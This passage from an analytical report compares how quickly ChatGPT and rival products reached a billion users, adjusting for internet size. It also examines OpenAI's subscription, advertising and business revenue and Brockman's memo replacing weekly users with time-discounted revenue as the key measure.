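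Meta released a separate Meta AI app only at the end of April 2025, so almost all of those users must have found the assistant inside another app. WhatsApp alone had 1.5 billion users in 2018. Meta needed only some of its existing users to try a new feature, which they could do without installing anything or visiting a new website.

It is also unclear how many of Meta AI's users meant to use it. Japan Today's *Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly* (2025), an AFP story, notes that Meta did not separate people who sought out the chatbot from passive users who came across it in other features. A monthly count gives passive users a lot of weight. If a third of an app's 3 billion users use its new assistant on one day a month, the assistant has a billion monthly users but only about 230 million in an average week.

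Meta last published a total for Meta AI in May 2025 and gave no weekly figure. Many of the billion people it counted may have been regular users, but the total isn't enough to conclude that Meta AI was as widely used as ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users that spring.

Google's figure for Gemini, by contrast, is for the Gemini app. Google began testing the chatbot in public in March 2023 under the name Bard. It announced a billion monthly users about 41 months later, on 11 August 2026, in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Gemini appears three months faster than ChatGPT only because Google counts monthly users. ChatGPT probably reached a billion monthly users in about 37 months, though on Sensor Tower's estimate for the app alone, the two products took about the same time.

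Google could also rely on Android. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* contrasts OpenAI, which built its audience from scratch, with Google, which counted people using the Gemini app across its ecosystem. Slightly more than a tenth of Gemini's users were on iPhones and iPads, according to 9to5Google (2026). Google doesn't control those devices, so most of these people must have chosen to install the app. Gemini's other users include people who opened it on the web and people whose Android phones already had it, and Google's total doesn't separate the two groups.

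People also used Gemini more often as it grew. Its daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, according to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026), while its monthly users roughly doubled, from 450 million to 950 million. The share of monthly users who opened Gemini on a given day must therefore have risen by about 40%.

Google's search features grew faster than either assistant. AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, had more than 1.5 billion users within a year of their debut in 2024. AI Mode, which answers searches conversationally, passed a billion monthly users within about nine months of its wider release in October 2025. If features added to existing products count, AI Overviews took over two and a half years less than ChatGPT to reach a billion users. But people who see a summary while searching have not chosen to use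 an AI product.

### Adjusting for the size of the internet

A billion users was a much larger share of the internet in 2012 than in 2026. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology, estimates that 6.3 billion people are online in 2026, or 76% of the world's population (ITU (2026)). The totals for earlier years in this table are approximate:

| Product and year | People online | One billion users as a share |
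|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | About 2.5 billion | 40% |
| Instagram, 2018 | About 3.9 billion | 26% |
| TikTok, 2021 | About 4.9 billion | 20% |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | 6.3 billion | 16% |

Better estimates of how many people were online would not change which product had the larger share. Facebook's share would have been as low as ChatGPT's only if 6.3 billion people, most of the world's population, had been online in 2012.

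A fairer test of speed is how long each product took to reach the same share of internet users. Facebook had 300 million users in September 2009, when about 1.8 billion people were online, so it had already reached ChatGPT's share of 16%. That was 67 months after its launch and 36 months after it opened to the public. Assuming steady growth between its published totals, TikTok reached 16% in about the autumn of 2020, roughly 37 months after its launch. ChatGPT took 44 months counting weekly users, and probably about 37 counting monthly users.

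On this measure, ChatGPT, TikTok and the public version of Facebook all took around three years. The figures are too rough to rank the three. Facebook's early totals are especially uncertain because the company announced "active users" before it adopted a formal monthly count.

The larger internet therefore explains much of why ChatGPT took fewer months than Facebook. The spread of mobile phones explains some of it too. Neither the iPhone nor its App Store existed when Facebook opened to the public, and even in 2012 only about 600 million of its billion users were on mobile devices, according to Inquirer Technology's *Facts and figures about Facebook* (2012). By 2026, 84% of people aged 10 and over owned a mobile phone and 97% of the world's population lived within reach of at least a 3G network, according to the same ITU study, as reported by 王 (2026) in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*. A company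 can now offer a new product to most of these people through two app stores. ChatGPT did not need the app stores at first, since it ran in a browser for almost six months before OpenAI released an app.

Free access is a weaker explanation for the difference, because Facebook, Instagram and TikTok were also free. ChatGPT became easier to try in April 2024, when OpenAI stopped requiring people to sign in. In 2006, Facebook asked new users for an email address and a mobile number. They also needed friends on Facebook to get much out of it, whereas ChatGPT was useful to people who knew no other users.

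### Which records does ChatGPT hold?

Sensor Tower's claim that ChatGPT was the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, which Gulf News reported, is well supported. McIntyre's *ChatGPT Has One Billion Users* quotes CNBC's report that the previous record holder was Google Maps, at around five years. Google Maps could not have held the record if TikTok took four years, so Sensor Tower may have counted TikTok from 2016. Statista puts Facebook Messenger at just under five years, and Messenger began with many users from Facebook. ChatGPT was faster than Google Maps, Messenger and TikTok, whichever start date is used for TikTok. Meta AI had no app of its own for most of its rise, and Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini was still far below a billion in May 2026.

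In March 2026, OpenAI made the broader prediction that it would be the fastest technology platform to reach one billion weekly users. Nobody can check this properly, because Meta and Google give monthly totals for their AI products. But Google's AI Overviews appear in a search engine that many people use every day. If two-thirds of their 1.5 billion monthly users saw one in a typical week, AI Overviews had a billion weekly users before ChatGPT had 600 million. OpenAI's claim is probably true only of products that people have to seek out.

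## What was a billion users worth to OpenAI?

OpenAI's revenue averaged about $42 a year per weekly user in late 2026. It had 1.2 billion weekly users and annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to twelve months) of roughly $50 billion. Greg Brockman said on 4 November that more than half of that revenue came from businesses, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026). Consumers therefore brought in at most about $21 a year per weekly user, and the great majority of users paid nothing.

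OpenAI earns money from personal use of ChatGPT through subscriptions and advertising. It also hopes ChatGPT will be easier to sell to employers whose staff already know it from home.

### How many users pay

The share of users who pay rose from about 5% in July 2025 to about 8% in December 2026, but part of the increase comes from a change in which plans OpenAI counted:

| Date | Paying users | Weekly users | Share | Plans covered |
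|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 35 million | 700 million | 5.0% | Plus and Pro |
| February 2026 | More than 50 million | More than 900 million | 5.6% | Individual plans |
| February 2026 | More than 59 million | More than 900 million | 6.6% | Individual and business plans |
| December 2026 | More than 100 million | More than 1.2 billion | 8.3% | Individual and business plans |

The 2025 figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). The February figures come from OpenAI, which listed individual subscribers and business users separately.

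The December total combines the two groups. Both *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) and *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026) describe it this way, but they rely on the same source, Business Insider. Counted the same way at both dates, the number of paying users grew by about 70% in nine months instead of doubling.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many of the 100 million are business users. If there were still only 9 million, the other 91 million were paying individuals, who made up 7.6% of weekly users. If the number of business users had tripled, paying individuals would be about 6% of weekly users. Both shares are higher than the share in February.

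Even the higher number is well below the 122 million consumer subscribers that OpenAI forecast for 2026, as Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. OpenAI expected the growth to come from the $8 Go plan, after three years in which most of its revenue came from the $20 Plus plan. Someone who moves from Plus to Go still counts as one subscriber but pays 60% less, although OpenAI can also show advertisements to people on Go.

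### Advertising

OpenAI began showing advertisements to American adults on the Free and Go plans in February 2026. They appear below ChatGPT's answers with a label marking them as sponsored. The business grew quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Annualised revenue | Countries | Advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | More than $100 million | United States | More than 600 |
| 31 August | $1 billion | More than 40 | Tens of thousands |
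| 21 October | – | 89 | More than 100,000 since launch |
| Before the November holidays | $2 billion | – | – |
| After 30 November | $3 billion | – | – |

The March figures come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*, the August figures from OpenAI, and the October count of countries from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, up from 63 in September, but 63 plus 26 is 89, so 83 is probably an error.

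Sarah Friar gave the last two revenue figures in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday, a big day for online shopping, so it may not last.

None of these rates is the amount OpenAI will earn in 2026. In April, OpenAI said it expected $2.5 billion from advertising that year, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI notches 1 billion ad milestone*. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, the August figure brought that target closer. But even if advertising earned revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion from its launch to the end of August, $2 billion until the end of November and $3 billion in December, the total for 2026 would be only about $1.3 billion. The true total must be lower because revenue started near zero.

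It is also unclear how well the advertisements work. Advertising agencies had complained of poor results a few days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI cited an online shop that earned three times what it spent, but one example picked by OpenAI is weak evidence about a typical advertiser.

Advertisers can reach far fewer people than the 1.2 billion in the headline count, because they can't reach anyone on the ad-free plans or in countries where OpenAI has not introduced advertisements. Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026) reports that about 85% of Free and Go users were eligible to see advertisements during the pilot, and that fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. If the 20% figure held for all of the roughly 1.1 billion people on those plans in December, fewer than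 220 million would see an advertisement each day.

OpenAI also keeps advertisements away from users under 18 and from conversations about health or politics, Doolpa reports. The health rule is costly because 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to Brockman.

### What free users cost

OpenAI's published figures don't separate the cost of serving free users from its other computing costs. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts the cost of all OpenAI's computing power in 2025 at more than $9 billion, or roughly $15 for each of the about 600 million people who used ChatGPT in an average week that year. Free users probably cost much less than that on average, because the total also covers computing for API customers and for subscribers, who use ChatGPT more than free users do.

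OpenAI's developer prices give another rough guide. On 30 July 2026, the day before Friar's essay about a billion active users, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra, a more capable model, by 20%. For every million tokens, developers now pay $0.20 for what they send to Luna (input) and $1.20 for what it writes back (output), according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Subscription prices stayed the same, but subscribers could use the two models more in Codex and ChatGPT Work before reaching their limits.

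Suppose a free user sends 3.7 messages a day, the average for all weekly users in July 2025, and each message takes 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. That is about 1,350 messages a year:

| | Before the price cut | After the price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one message | $0.004 | $0.0008 |
| Price of a year's messages | $5.40 | $1.08 |
| Advertising revenue per Free or Go user, at December's annualised rate | $2.70 | $2.70 |

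In this example, advertising would more than cover the cost of a free user at the new price, but only half the cost at the old price. The real cost could be quite different, because the free plan used a different model and the price developers pay differs from OpenAI's own cost. Long conversations also need far more than 1,000 tokens of input, because the model processes earlier messages again with each new one.

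OpenAI attributed the price cuts to efficiency, but the only saving in serving costs it quantified was 20%, for the larger model GPT-5.6 Sol. Either Luna's serving costs fell by much more than 20%, or OpenAI accepted a lower margin to attract more use. Developers would have to use five times as many Luna tokens for OpenAI to earn as much from it as before.

Free users are unlikely to be the main cause of OpenAI's losses. 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*, reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of −109%, so OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Even at $5.40 a year each, 1.1 billion free users would cost about $1.5 billion a quarter, or 7% of that spending. They would account for half of it only if each cost about seven times that much.

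### Sales to businesses

By early November 2026, businesses had overtaken consumers as OpenAI's largest source of revenue, sooner than the company had expected. In April, its chief revenue officer had written that businesses supplied more than 40% of revenue and would match consumers by the end of the year (Dresser (2026), in *The next phase of enterprise AI*).

Dresser gave some of the credit to ChatGPT's popularity, because employees at most companies already know how to use it. That reduces "rollout friction", the time and training that new software usually requires. This is a plausible explanation for sales of ChatGPT seats but a poor one for sales through the API, whose end users may never have opened ChatGPT.

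Business revenue also grew much too fast for user growth alone to explain it. OpenAI's annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026, while weekly users rose by around a fifth.

Anthropic's success shows that a company can sell AI to businesses without a huge consumer audience. Its revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), although Sensor Tower put Claude's audience in May at less than a quarter of ChatGPT's. A large audience may still help OpenAI sell to businesses. A better test would be to compare its sales to companies where many employees already used ChatGPT with its sales to similar companies where few did.

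### Why investors followed the user count

OpenAI cited its number of weekly users when it announced new funding in October 2024, March 2025 and February 2026. The February round brought in $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank and valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. With that money included, the valuation was about $930 per weekly user, many times what OpenAI earned from each user in a year.

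Investors had few better figures to rely on. OpenAI is a private company that does not publish full accounts, and leaked revenue figures often use non-standard methods, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates annualised revenue.

Income forecasts also depend on the number of users. In late 2025, OpenAI expected 8.5% of 2.6 billion weekly users, or about 220 million people, to pay by 2030, Reuters reported. If ChatGPT stayed at 1.2 billion users, more than 18% of them would have to pay to reach 220 million subscribers. Investors who believed the forecast therefore had good reason to worry when user growth slowed.

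ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users by December 2026, but Constantin reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to Forlini, OpenAI had already lowered both the valuation and the amount it was seeking. Meanwhile, Anthropic had gone public in November, and its shares were trading 45% above their initial price.

### An investment or a distraction?

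Friar argued in September 2026 that OpenAI's consumer and business products strengthen each other. In Friar's account, one investment in a model improves ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and people who use ChatGPT at home bring that familiarity to work. Advertising helps pay for free access, which lets people discover what AI can do for them. In July, Friar had said that OpenAI learns from its users where to improve its products and add computing power.

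The part about shared investment is the most convincing. OpenAI trains a model once, however many people use it, so another free user adds only the cost of answering their messages. But OpenAI would need powerful models for its business customers anyway, and those customers could pay for them without a billion free users.

Sceptics think that a large, mostly free audience doesn't justify OpenAI's spending and may distract it from more profitable work. Brockman responded to the charge of distraction in Thompson (2026), *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called the billion users an investment that would gain value as models improved, according to a summary by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*. He also said that about a third of Americans used ChatGPT every week.

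But Brockman conceded that people who use ChatGPT like a search engine may not notice when the model gets smarter. This is a serious problem for the investment argument, because OpenAI spends heavily on smarter models. If most free users can't tell the difference, they have little reason to pay for a smarter one.

The sceptics have the stronger case on spending. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, and even $3 billion a year from advertising would cover only a small part. Friar has a better case on free access, because advertising to free users may soon bring in enough to cover the cost of their messages.

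### Brockman's memo

On 3 December 2026, Brockman told employees in a memo that weekly users would no longer be OpenAI's most important measure of success. Bloomberg saw the memo and reported on it the next day. The new measure is "time-discounted revenue", which 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026) explains as expected future revenue converted to its value today.

The standard calculation divides revenue R, expected in t years, by a factor that depends on the annual discount rate d:

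present value = R / (1 + d)^t

At a 20% discount rate, for example, $100 million received in six months is worth about $91 million today, while the same amount received in two years is worth about $69 million, so a project that pays off sooner ranks higher. Brockman also told staff to plan most projects around periods such as six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI".

Constantin reports that Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" that requires "a second step to turn into revenue". So a new feature that attracts 50 million free users would now have to compete with one that attracts far fewer people but persuades them to pay. At December's rate, 50 million free users would bring in about $135 million a year from advertising, the same as about 560,000 new Plus subscribers would pay.

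The memo was part of OpenAI's preparations to go public in 2027. Brockman expected investors to examine its business figures more closely, and OpenAI had missed revenue targets earlier in the year. A person familiar with the company's plans told Bloomberg that it still intends to increase its number of weekly users.
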